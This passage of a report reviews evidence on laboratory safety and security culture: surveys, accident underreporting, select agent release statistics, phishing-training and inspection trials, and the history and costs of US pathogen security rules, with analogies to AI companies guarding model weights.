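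Schroeder also studied what makes researchers see their work as risky, according to a conference talk reported in *What Affects Researchers' Risk Perception in Academic Labs?* (Bechtold, 2018). Schroeder judged that more than half of academic researchers underestimated their risk. The risk they saw was unrelated to their age, their experience or whether they had taken safety training. Those who saw a high risk were much more likely to wear a lab coat and eye protection. Gloves were an exception, worn more regularly because they also keep bacteria and skin oils out of the experiment. A security measure that makes a researcher's own work easier, such as a login key that is quicker than a password, may catch on for the same reason.

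The sample is the survey's main weakness. The organizers emailed scientists registered on Nature's website. They also emailed research leaders and encouraged them to pass the survey on to their staff. People who finished the nearly 100 questions probably cared about safety more than most, or had a bad experience to report. Those who cared more would make laboratories look better than they are, those with bad experiences would make them look worse, and nobody knows which effect was larger. Some safety experts also thought the survey was too broad to support firm conclusions.

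### Professors and their staff

The gap between senior and junior researchers is harder to dismiss, because both groups were recruited in the same way. The University of Maryland found similar gaps when it surveyed 81 of its principal investigators, the professors who run laboratories, and 143 other researchers, mostly students and staff. The table combines results from the 2012 survey with those in the university's *Research Safety Survey*, which began in 2014.

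| Statement | Survey | Senior researchers or professors agreeing | Junior or other researchers agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate safety measures are in place | 2012 | 94% | 69% |
| Safety takes precedence over all other priorities | 2012 | 36% | 12% |
| People work alone in the laboratory every day | 2012 | 26% | about 40% |
| The professor has set clear rules for working alone | Maryland | 81% | 50% |
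| The professor gives feedback on people's safety performance | Maryland | 75% | 45% |
| New hazardous materials or procedures need prior approval | Maryland | 92% | 68% |
| People can report unsafe conditions without fear of reprisal | Maryland | 96% | 87% |
| I wear the required protective equipment | Maryland | 92% | 89% |

At Maryland, professors and other researchers almost agreed about their own protective equipment. They disagreed most about what the professor does, which suggests that professors overrate their own supervision or that their instructions do not reach everyone. Half of the professors spent less than two hours a day in the laboratory, whereas 58 percent of the other researchers spent six hours or more, so junior researchers are better witnesses to daily practice. They may be wrong about whether a written rule exists, but a rule about working alone protects few of them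 if half the staff have not heard of it, which is also how Texas Tech's 100-milligram limit on explosives failed.

*Safety climate in university laboratories* drew a similar conclusion from a survey of European universities, where supervisors also gave higher ratings. *Safety climate in university laboratories. Part II* warns that studies that question mainly supervisors are unrepresentative. The same warning applies when an outside rater sends a questionnaire to an AI company and the head of security answers it.

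Maryland reported a margin of error of 7 percentage points for all 224 respondents, but that figure accounts only for chance variation in a random sample. For the 81 professors alone, it would be about 11 points. More importantly, the sample was not random, because only an estimated 15 to 20 percent of professors and 4 to 7 percent of other researchers took part. If researchers who feared reprisals were also afraid to fill in the survey, the reported 87 percent who felt free to report problems could be far too high, and the margin of error would not account for this.

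### Why accidents go unreported

In *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, David Manheim distinguishes three reasons an accident may not become public: nobody notices it, a worker notices it but doesn't report it, or the institution receives a report and keeps it private. In January 2020, Manheim surveyed biosafety officers about the second and third through a mailing list of ABSA International, their professional association. The 60 officers who completed the survey together worked with more than 5,000 laboratory staff, and 41 of the officers were responsible for at least one BSL-3 laboratory.

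Almost all the officers' institutions required staff to report exposure to at least some pathogens, but 63 percent of the officers said reports did not usually leave the institution. Only two officers said the law required staff to report near misses. Most described reporting them as an internal policy or simply good practice. One officer guessed that staff at their institution reported far fewer than 5 percent of near misses, but perhaps over 95 percent of incidents with more dangerous pathogens, such as select agents.

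Eighty-two percent of the officers agreed that staff understood why reporting mattered for their own safety, and the same share agreed that staff had significant reasons not to report. Of the 49 officers who saw such reasons, 59 percent cited loss of funding, 51 percent loss of a job, 51 percent the difficulty of reporting, and 49 percent social pressure. One officer who had moved from a "punitive" safety culture to an "understanding" one saw more reporting, but staff still feared for their jobs. Another said legal penalties for silence were one reason staff do report, but added that the system had to be non-punitive to work. Manheim pointed out that an institution can penalize people who hide accidents without punishing those who report them. An AI company could adopt both rules for lost laptops and leaked passwords, provided that staff believe they won't be punished for reporting.

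These are officers' opinions about other people's motives. The officers may not know why a student kept quiet, since the student did not talk to them. By Manheim's conservative estimate, fewer than 9 percent of eligible people responded, and officers at the laboratories with the most relaxed rules were probably the least likely to answer. No respondent reported overseeing a BSL-4 laboratory. The only two who had more than 100 people working at BSL-3 left the BSL-4 question blank. Manheim suspected that they did this deliberately, because so few BSL-4 laboratories exist that an answer could identify them. A survey of the few leading AI companies would also risk identifying its respondents.

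Manheim believed this was the first survey of how biological laboratories report accidents, but Allison Chamberlain and colleagues had already asked American biosafety professionals about training and incident reporting in 2008.

A few studies have measured underreporting more directly by comparing what workers say privately with what they reported officially. At a Brazilian institute that breeds laboratory animals, workers described 29 accidents in questionnaires. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* found no official report for 13 of them, or 45 percent. Workers had reported none of the five scratches, but had reported both cases in which biological material touched someone's eyes, mouth or other mucous membranes. In Kenya, 89 of 116 laboratory staff, most of them in public health facilities, had experienced an incident, and 63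 percent of those 89 had reported it. *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* found that they were more likely to report injuries from needles and other sharp objects than other incidents. Only 22 percent worked somewhere with a system for reporting exposures, so many of the rest may have had nobody to report to.

An anonymous Belgian survey covering 2007 to 2012 also found many previously unknown events. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports that the Belgian researchers extrapolated to about 1,000 possible accidents a year across research and clinical laboratories. That number is rough, but all three studies found that official records miss a large share of accidents, especially the minor ones that an organization could learn from with the least harm.

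### What the official counts can show

American laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a select agent to the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together. A loss means that a laboratory cannot account for material. A release means that someone was exposed at work or that material escaped its primary containment, for example in a spill outside a safety cabinet. For 2024 the program counted 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts, and nobody fell ill.

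The program's report to Congress for 2018, which the conservative legal group Judicial Watch published, listed 193 releases and eight losses. Reported releases thus rose by 41 percent in six years. Whether this reflects a decline in safety depends partly on where the reports came from.

| Source of the release reports | 2018 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories registered to work with select agents | 66 | 83 | +26% |
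| Unregistered laboratories | 127 | 190 | +50% |
| Total | 193 | 273 | +41% |

Most reports come from unregistered laboratories, typically in hospitals, where staff open a patient's sample without knowing that it contains a dangerous organism. These laboratories can have more releases because more patients are infected. A useful denominator for them would be the number of times a select agent is found in a sample. Laboratories made 1,484 such findings in 2024, although some of these were made by registered laboratories.

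The registered laboratories are a better measure of safety culture because their staff know what they are handling. Suppose that they reported half of their releases in 2018, so the 66 reports represented 132 releases. The 50 percent is invented, but the Brazilian figures make it plausible. At least three different histories would then produce 83 reports in 2024.

| What changed by 2024 | Actual releases | Share reported | Reports | Already reported, out of 40 found independently |
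|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accidents | 166 | 50% | 83 | 20 |
| Better reporting | 132 | 63% | 83 | 25 |
| Fewer accidents, much better reporting | 104 | 80% | 83 | 32 |

The count alone doesn't show whether a laboratory system has become 26 percent more accident-prone or 21 percent safer. Answering that requires knowing how many releases actually happened, which an independent check can estimate. Suppose auditors find 40 releases through blood tests and anonymous interviews, and 20 of them are in the official log. This suggests staff report about half of all releases, so if the log contains 83, the true total is about 166. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many in the next catch are marked. The estimate of releases tends to be too low, because a dramatic accident is likely to appear in both the log and the audit.

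Even the true number of releases would have to be divided by the amount of work done. If researchers had spent twice as many hours with select agents in 2024 as in 2018, the rise from 132 releases to 166 would mean fewer releases per hour. The program does not publish hours. It reports that 230 organizations were registered at the end of 2024 and that 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents, which gives about 19 reported releases per 1,000 approved people. This rate does not show how much work was done, because some approved people may work in the laboratory every day and others may never enter it.

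Canada has required laboratories to report incidents to a national system since 2015, and it publishes an exposure rate. Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*, counted 40 confirmed exposures, or 3.8 per 100 active licenses. Licenses are a crude denominator because they don't measure how much work laboratories do. The rate fell in 2020, but *Laboratory exposure to human pathogens and toxins, Canada 2020* notes that the pandemic had closed many laboratories for part of that year, and these laboratories kept their licenses. Canada also records incidents in which nobody was exposed. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, found 355 of these from 2016 to 2022, almost as many as the 361 confirmed exposures.

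How an organization defines an incident can affect its count as much as how its staff behave. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains that a spill inside a safety cabinet is not reportable under the select agent rules, because the worker was protected. NIH requires a report of the same spill, but only if the organism contains recombinant DNA, which is genetic material combined in the laboratory. Similarly, an AI company that starts counting every misdirected email as a security incident will suddenly appear more careless, even if its employees behave as they did before.

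The counts are least informative about deliberate harm. Eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping errors, such as vials that someone had used up or destroyed without updating the inventory, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth. The counts include no thefts, but an accurate inventory of vials does not rule out theft, because a thief can copy bacteria, like model weights, and leave the original in place.

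### Scoring a culture

An organization can assess its own culture with a ready-made questionnaire. An international working group on biosafety and biosecurity culture (2020) issued one as a working draft, which the US Department of Health and Human Services hosts. The questionnaire adapts a model of safety and security culture from the nuclear industry and treats accidents and deliberate misuse together. Staff rate 80 statements, 20 each on management systems, behavior, guiding principles, and beliefs. Several would suit an AI company almost unchanged, such as those on whether the organization has a program against insider threats and whether it is ever acceptable to follow an authorized colleague through a restricted door.

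The scoring has two flaws that matter to anyone who copies it. Each answer earns from 1 point for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and the total becomes a percentage. "Not applicable" and "I don't know" share a box worth 0, so a new employee who does not know whether an insider threat program exists lowers the score more than a veteran who is certain there is none. The threshold for green, which means "adequate to excellent", is also low. A respondent can reach the required 61 percent by agreeing with one statement and neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the other 19.

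Some statements are nearly identical. Two of the first 20 are about whether there is an up-to-date list of people authorized to handle biological agents. In the working group's example of a completed form, the imaginary respondent agrees with one and disagrees with the other. Survey designers sometimes repeat a question to catch careless answers, but here the scorer adds up both answers. The working group recommends combining the scores with records, interviews and observation of what people do. This is sensible, because almost everyone will agree with statements such as "I always comply with all laws", including an employee who is stealing.

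There is only weak evidence that good scores on safety questionnaires predict fewer accidents. These questionnaires measure what psychologists call safety climate, which is how staff perceive the priority of safety at a given time. In *Safety Climate Measurement*, Keiser and Payne (2017) studied 746 staff in five kinds of university laboratory to see whether questions tailored to a setting predict safety outcomes better than general ones. Researchers had long used both types, but Keiser and Payne wrote that nobody had rigorously compared them.

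The direction of cause is also unclear. In 2010, Jeremy Beus, Payne and two colleagues pooled earlier studies of safety climate and found that injuries predicted an organization's climate better than its climate predicted injuries. A low score may partly reflect people's memory of a recent accident. In Schroeder's analysis of the 2012 survey, students whose professors took an active part in safety reported fewer accidents, perhaps because the professors prevented them. But the same students rated the professors and recalled the accidents, and a student who has just been hurt may judge the professor more harshly.

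A proper test is difficult because the events are rare. Two departments of 100 people, one with the average rate of reported select agent releases and one with half that rate, would together have about 1.4 releases a year. A researcher would need roughly 70 releases, or about 50 years of records, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling many laboratories would reduce the number of years needed. It would not help with thefts, which the program put at zero, so a company that surveys its security culture has to check the results against something more common, such as how many people can open a file they do not need.

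### Watching a university change its habits

Ethnographers avoid some of these problems by watching people work. From 2001 to 2007, Ruthanne Huising, Susan Silbey and a team of other researchers studied an American research university that they call Eastern. They sat in on meetings, worked in laboratories, interviewed staff and traced more than 30 practical questions about the rules from the first query to an answer. *Governing the gap* (2011) describes the results.

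Eastern, a university with more than 500 laboratories, had no record of spills or toxic emissions. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected it for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations. Both the agency and the university considered all but one minor. The serious violation was that nobody could say who was responsible for what. One laboratory might be a model of good practice, while another had no accidents but could not show what it did to prevent them. Eastern agreed to build a management system that made scientists and their departments responsible for following the rules, and it hired coordinators to help them.

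The coordinators had worked in laboratories but were not experts on radiation, germs or chemicals. The university's existing safety specialists mostly ignored the coordinators. One specialist said of earlier reforms that staff had learned to "ignore it until it goes away". The official checklist did not help much either. One item was whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use", but there was no explanation of what was appropriate or whether a five-minute break counted as "not in use".

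When a scientist asked what could go down the sink, the coordinators compared notes at their weekly meetings and discovered that they had received conflicting advice. They asked specialists, scientists, the facilities department and even a coordinator's spouse. Some scientists were pouring chemical waste into small drains because they believed that a treatment system in the basement would purify it. One building had once had such a system, and some buildings from the 1960s had tanks that neutralized acid. Over 40 years, renovations had disconnected or removed several of them. Scientists had also moved to other buildings and taught their students the old habit.

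No single person at Eastern had known all this. The specialists knew about the tanks and allowed for them in their advice but did not explain their reasons, so scientists took advice that was right for one building and applied it in another where it was wrong. AI engineers could easily do the same by applying a habit from a test system that holds nothing valuable to other systems, if they assume that some filter elsewhere in the network will catch mistakes.

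The coordinators settled on a sticker above the sinks that listed 11 categories of substances people could pour away. Everything else had to go into bottles for collection. The specialists objected that no single list could be right for every laboratory, and that this one would create unnecessary waste. The coordinators accepted both drawbacks because people could follow the list, and they could still make exceptions with individual scientists.

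Huising and Silbey call this approach relational regulation. The coordinators shared their difficulties, asked anyone who might know, combined the answers, and agreed on a workable rule. Outside pressure, unscheduled time in the working day, and managers who did not control every step made this possible. An AI company that fills its security staff's calendar with audits would remove that unscheduled time. Eastern's senior managers did not see the work that made their system function, so they could easily have cut it to save money.

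The fieldwork explains how rules turn into habits much better than the surveys do, because the researchers observed the laboratories and heard the arguments themselves. However, it covers only one wealthy university with unusually committed leaders and has no comparison group. Huising and Silbey judged success by how closely practice followed the rules. They did not show that the sticker prevented any harm, which would have been very difficult at a university with no recorded spills. In a later article, *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (2013), they attributed the difficulty of governing academic laboratories partly to professors' status and partly to how hard the work is for outsiders to understand. AI companies can change researchers' status more easily than they can make the work understandable to outsiders.

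The coordinators' approach also transfers less well to security than to safety. They aimed for practice close to the rules and tolerated some variation. A few laboratories that still pour the wrong chemical down the sink cause only a little pollution, whereas a single careless team is enough to let an attacker in.

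## Controlled trials of training and inspection

After a lapse, organizations usually send everyone on a course and order more inspections. Accident reports and surveys cannot show whether either works, because people who take a course may differ from those who don't. A controlled trial assigns the training or inspections at random, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to them. The best trials of security training deal with phishing, in which an attacker sends a forged email to get someone to open a harmful file or type a password into a fake website.

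### Two trials of phishing training

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails. Anyone who falls for one sees a page that explains the mistake and offers advice, a practice known as embedded training.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) report a 15-month trial at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. They sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Only half of these employees were assigned to see a training page if they fell for one. The half assigned to training clicked more often (3,593 times against 3,087) and took 27 percent more dangerous actions, such as submitting a password (2,730 against 2,155).

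Nobody had to read the training page, so the trial did not test compulsory training. In a questionnaire afterward, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have concluded that the company was catching bad emails for them, but this is little more than a guess, because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire.

A larger trial had a slightly better result. In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a research university's medical center, sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, one a month for eight months. Ho, Mirian and colleagues published the results in 2025 in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, which was either general or adapted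 to the email they had clicked on.

Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 percent. Averaged over the trial's ten phishing emails, just under 14 percent of untrained employees clicked, compared with about 12 percent of trained ones, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more than training. Only 1.8 percent of recipients fell for a message about a suspended Outlook account, but 30.8 percent fell for one about vacation policy. After eight months, 56 percent of all employees had clicked at least once.

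One reason for the small effect is that employees rarely studied the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who had finished an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to fail later than those who had started one without finishing. People who finish optional exercises may be more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the difference, because people who finished the plain advice pages showed no such advantage. Their argument is suggestive at best, because finishing the exercise meant answering every question, which may have selected more diligent people than scrolling to the end of a page did.

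UC San Diego Health also requires all employees to take an annual security course. Those who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. Since everybody had to take the course, there was no untrained group, so this comparison would miss any benefit that lasted more than a year.

Ho and colleagues also describe *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller trial by Lain's group. Embedded training reduced failures a little, but no more than an email that merely warned people of the consequences of failing again. The useful part of the training may therefore be the reminder that phishing exists.

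Companies that sell training report much larger gains. *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026) reports that the vendor KnowBe4 found organizations in Africa could cut susceptibility by 79 percent after a year of training. A before-and-after figure like this is hard to interpret without an untrained group that received the same emails. UC San Diego Health, for example, could have recorded a 94 percent "improvement" without any training by sending the vacation email first and the Outlook email a year later.

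### Who still clicks in a company of 3,000

Relative reductions can make small effects sound large. In the San Diego trial, 11.06 percent of untrained employees fell for a fake request to sign a document through Docusign, compared with an average of 10.0 percent in the four training groups, a relative reduction of about 10 percent. If everyone in a company of 3,000 received that email, about 332 would click if none were trained, and about 300 if all were.

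The table applies the same calculation to five of the emails.

| Subject of the email | Would click untrained | Would click trained | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 49 | 56 | +16% |
| Problem with a login account | 103 | 34 | −67% |
| Docusign request | 332 | 300 | −10% |
| Traffic ticket | 612 | 548 | −10% |
| Vacation policy | 931 | 923 | −1% |

If each click were a laboratory injury, the Docusign row would mean 32 fewer people hurt, but an attacker who needs only one password could still get it from any of 300 people. To have even a 50 percent chance that none of the 3,000 people clicks, the company would need a click rate of about 0.023 percent, or one person in 4,300, assuming that people click independently. Training worked best on the login email, but the click rate after training was still almost 50 times as high as that.

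How much a click matters depends on what the person who clicked can access. Suppose ten employees can read the model weights. At the Docusign rates, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 69 percent without training and 65 percent with it. Cutting the group to five untrained people would lower the chance to 44 percent. On these numbers, removing access that people don't need reduces the risk far more than training does.

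Ho and colleagues reached a similar view and thought technical defenses would probably be a better use of money. They suggested physical login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine website. *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (Sataua, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly a quarter of security professionals said multifactor login, a more basic defense, was still optional at their company. In the same survey, 44 percent said an AI-driven phishing attack had got through in the past year.

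Warnings on suspicious emails also worked well in Lain's trial. Employees who saw a short warning above the simulated emails clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in an equally large group without warnings. Adding reasons for the suspicion made no significant difference. The effect in ordinary use is probably smaller than this 64 percent reduction, because the company put the warnings only on its simulated emails. A real filter would also flag innocent messages, and people might learn to ignore the warnings.

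### The case for training

Defenders of training say that critics are measuring the wrong thing. In *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, Townsend (2026) describes an argument, based on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, for measuring leaked passwords and employees' reports as well as clicks. The case for measuring reports is strong because a single prompt report can let a security team remove the email from everyone else's inbox. Having more employees raises the chance that someone will report an attack as well as the chance that someone will fall for it.

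Lain's trial shows that employees can help a company detect phishing by reporting suspicious emails. The company added a button for reporting them, and about 10 percent of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that if 100 people at a company of 1,000 got the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them very probably within five minutes. Employees did not tire of reporting over the 15 months. About two-thirds of their reports were accurate, and software sorted them well enough that the IT department had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day by hand.

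Reporting is less effective against an attacker who writes to one carefully chosen researcher, because nobody else receives the email. The simulated emails imitated mass campaigns, and Lain and colleagues were unsure whether their results would apply to companies full of software engineers. There is some reason for optimism, because office staff who used computers all day reported 22 percent of the simulated emails they received, about twice the rate of people who rarely used computers.

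Neither trial shows that training makes people report more. The San Diego trial did not examine reporting, and Lain's trial gave everyone the reporting button. Lain's trial did vary the feedback people got, and those who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. However, the analysis moved people who had reported only harmless emails into the group without such feedback, which could make the feedback look more effective than it was. Thanking people for a report is still worth trying because it takes little effort.

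The other defense of training is that it shows staff what management cares about. A scientist who has to take a security course alongside the receptionist learns that the rules apply to everyone. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that a warning email worked as well as a lesson, although that finding also suggests that an hour of training isn't needed to send the message. A dull course may even suggest to staff that the organization only wants a certificate, which is roughly how many scientists in the 2012 laboratory survey saw their safety training. American research funders now require security training of many grant holders, and AI companies list it among their security commitments. Completion rates will therefore be easy to find, but they are very weak evidence of what people do when a convincing email arrives.

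### Inspections that came by lottery

Inspection has a better record than training, at least in reducing injuries. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected. Injuries at the inspected firms fell 9.4 percent relative to the comparison firms (confidence interval about 2 to 18 percent), and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent.

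They took their figures from workers' compensation claims rather than firms' injury logs, because inspections often lead firms to record more of their injuries. Levine (2012), testifying to Congress about the study, said the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

The finding of "no detectable job loss" is slightly weaker than it sounds. The employment estimates made a loss of more than about half a percent unlikely, but the sales estimates were much less precise and were compatible with a fall of 8 percent. About 4 percent of inspected firms closed, compared with about 6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

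The word "randomized" also needs a qualification. The agency chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they built a comparison group by matching each inspected firm with one of similar size in the same industry and region. A Department of Labor review therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence as moderate. The reviewers were still fairly confident that inspections explained at least part of the decline, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

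The same three researchers later obtained the actual lottery lists for a federal program that targeted workplaces with very high injury rates. Their sample covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reported in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). But *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reported that each inspection prevented 9 percent of serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 injuries per workplace.

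The lower figure is the effect of being picked in the lottery. It is diluted because, within four years, inspectors had visited 78 percent of the workplaces that were picked and 28 percent of those that were not. The higher figure is an estimate of the effect of an actual visit. It rests on more assumptions but is more useful for deciding whether to send an inspector.

The prospect of an inspection alone does not seem to have reduced injuries. Workplaces with injury rates just above the program's cutoff were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. But Johnson and colleagues found that among workplaces inspectors did not visit, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterward. This is not a fair test of deterrence, because employers did not know they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced. Still, it suggests that organizations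 should not expect much from a program that rarely carries out inspections.

Inspectors in these programs could also fine employers, whereas Texas Tech's safety office had no power over professors. The trials therefore don't support internal audits that end only in a recommendation. They also don't show whether the fines, the advice or the repairs produced the results. Repairs would carry over best to security, because a guard on a machine protects workers who forget their training, much as a login key protects an employee who types a password into a fake website.

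None of these trials took place in a research laboratory. Most of the inspected workplaces were factories, warehouses and nursing homes, and the San Diego employees were mainly clinical and office staff. The closest study, which Ho and colleagues summarize, covered 2,000 employees at an American research university. Those who had completed security training were more likely to click on a phishing link than those who had not. But the researchers did not truly randomize who took the training, and up to six months passed between the course and the test email.

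An AI company could run a better experiment by randomly choosing which of its research teams get an unannounced review of their access rights. Six months later, it could count how many people in each team can still open files they do not need.

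## Security rules for dangerous pathogens

The employers in the inspection trials answered to agencies that could fine them. Biologists came under that kind of authority late, and until 1997 no federal rule limited who in the United States could acquire the bacteria that cause plague. Biologists had written their first common safety rules themselves, to guard against accidents.

### Asilomar and the local committees

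In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that this recombinant DNA could turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk.

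NIH turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976. They apply to institutions that take NIH money for such research, and the main penalty for breaking them is losing that money. A biosafety committee at each institution makes most of the decisions. It must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution. The committee reads a researcher's plan, checks the proposed containment and can refuse approval. Texas Tech's chemists had no comparable committee to review their plan when they decided to make 10 grams of explosive.

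The organizers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. The local committees therefore asked whether an organism might escape, and had no particular reason to ask who might steal it. Twenty years later, American biology had a working biosafety system but very little biosecurity.

### How the select agent rules grew

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports that Harris faxed a false letterhead that made his home look like a laboratory, and the collection shipped the vials. Its staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about slow delivery. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to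 wire fraud.

Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on a list of select agents. Morse, a CDC scientist, co-chaired the committee that designed the controls. The American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 members for comments, and the final rule included many of their suggestions. The rule took effect in 1997 and covered only laboratories that sent or received a listed agent.

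The gap this left became obvious after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories had anthrax bacteria, and the list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had kept its samples in the freezer since 1997 had never needed to register. An AI company would have the same gap if it logged every new download of its model weights but never searched for copies made before the log began. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required anyone who possessed a select agent to register, and barred certain people from possessing one.

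In 2008, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had researched anthrax at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick for nearly 30 years. Ivins died before any trial. The case shifted attention from strangers like Harris to approved staff. In 2012, the government added stricter requirements for 13 "Tier 1" agents, including anthrax and Ebola, that could do the most damage if misused.

### What a laboratory has to do

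The table draws on Morse and on Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*.

| Step | Any select agent | Added for Tier 1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Register the laboratory and its agents with the government; name a responsible official | Security plan coordinated with safety and security staff |
| Screen staff | FBI checks each person's records, now every three years | Employer investigates the person's background before granting access |
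| Assess suitability | Only the repeated FBI check | Continuing assessment; staff report their own and colleagues' problems; annual briefing on insider threats |
| Keep an inventory | Record what is in long-term storage, how much, and when and why anyone used it | The same |
| Restrict access | Two physical barriers; an approved person escorts everyone else | Three barriers, intrusion alarm, guards or police within 15 minutes, screening of visitors and vehicles |
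| Prove that samples are dead | Use a method tested in-house and check for survivors | The same |
| Report | Report any theft, loss or release immediately | Procedures for telling the police about suspicious activity |
| Accept inspections | Federal inspectors examine the site and its records | The same |

The FBI checks whether the law bars a person from access. The law excludes people under indictment for or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the country illegally, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and people dishonorably discharged from the military. It also excludes most visitors from countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. The government can also deny access to anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. The check cannot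 identify a person who intends harm but has nothing disqualifying on record.

Personnel suitability programs are meant to cover that case. The employer checks a person's background and behavior before granting access and continues to monitor them afterward. Some institutions include a yearly meeting with a psychiatrist. The people Berger and colleagues consulted said the checks could cost over $2,000 per person. The programs depend heavily on coworkers' willingness to report each other.

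The requirement to prove that samples are dead began in 2017, after the military's accidental shipments of live anthrax. It covers every select agent.

### What the rules cost

In 2010, Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how the laws of 2001 and 2002 had affected research. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola, excluding those the rules would not affect, such as review articles, and divided the count by research funding. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent, for comparison. Morse reports the averages in the first two columns of figures. The last column divides each increase by the increase for *Klebsiella*, to remove the effect of any general rise in the cost of research on bacteria and viruses.

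| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper | Increase relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

Dias and colleagues summarized this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. That roughly matches the figures before the comparison with *Klebsiella*, but with the comparison, the increase for Ebola is only about 50 percent.

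Even the lower figures probably overstate the effect of the rules, because funding for biodefense research rose steeply at the same time. Suppose that funding for one germ rises from $10 million to $100 million, and the number of papers from 170 to 300. Output falls from 17 papers per million dollars to 3, the same drop as for anthrax. But the original laboratories might still produce 170 papers with their $10 million, while the other $90 million pays for new buildings, vaccine tests and newcomers who have not published yet. The comparison with *Klebsiella* cannot correct for this, because funding for *Klebsiella* research did not rise as steeply.

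Morse objected that the study ignored the type of research and the rising cost of animal experiments at BSL-3 and BSL-4. This objection is strong, since a vaccine test in monkeys costs far more per paper than work in a dish. Morse also pointed out that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants, but this should have affected *Klebsiella* researchers too, so the comparison already allows for it. Morse had helped design the original rules and so had some stake in the answer. A better comparison would be research on a germ that needs BSL-3 and was not on the list, but whose study was also funded with biodefense money.

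Several harms that scientists had feared did not appear. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports no mass exodus from the field and no sign that a few "gatekeeper" institutions had taken it over. More new authors entered select agent research than before, but many soon left. Turnover did not rise in the same way among *Klebsiella* researchers. American scientists wrote fewer anthrax papers with foreign colleagues, but the decline was in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The rules should have mattered least there, which makes it harder to blame them for the decline.

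Scientists' accounts are more direct evidence of delay. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, the Army virologist Lisa Hensley recalled getting clearance for a BSL-4 laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter a BSL-3 laboratory for training. Hensley worked under additional Army rules, so other laboratories may have been faster. Berger and colleagues heard that the FBI check took one to a few months for American citizens and could take much longer for foreigners, whose records are harder to obtain. Until it was complete, new staff could do little or no select agent work. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they could not afford to pay them while they waited for clearance.

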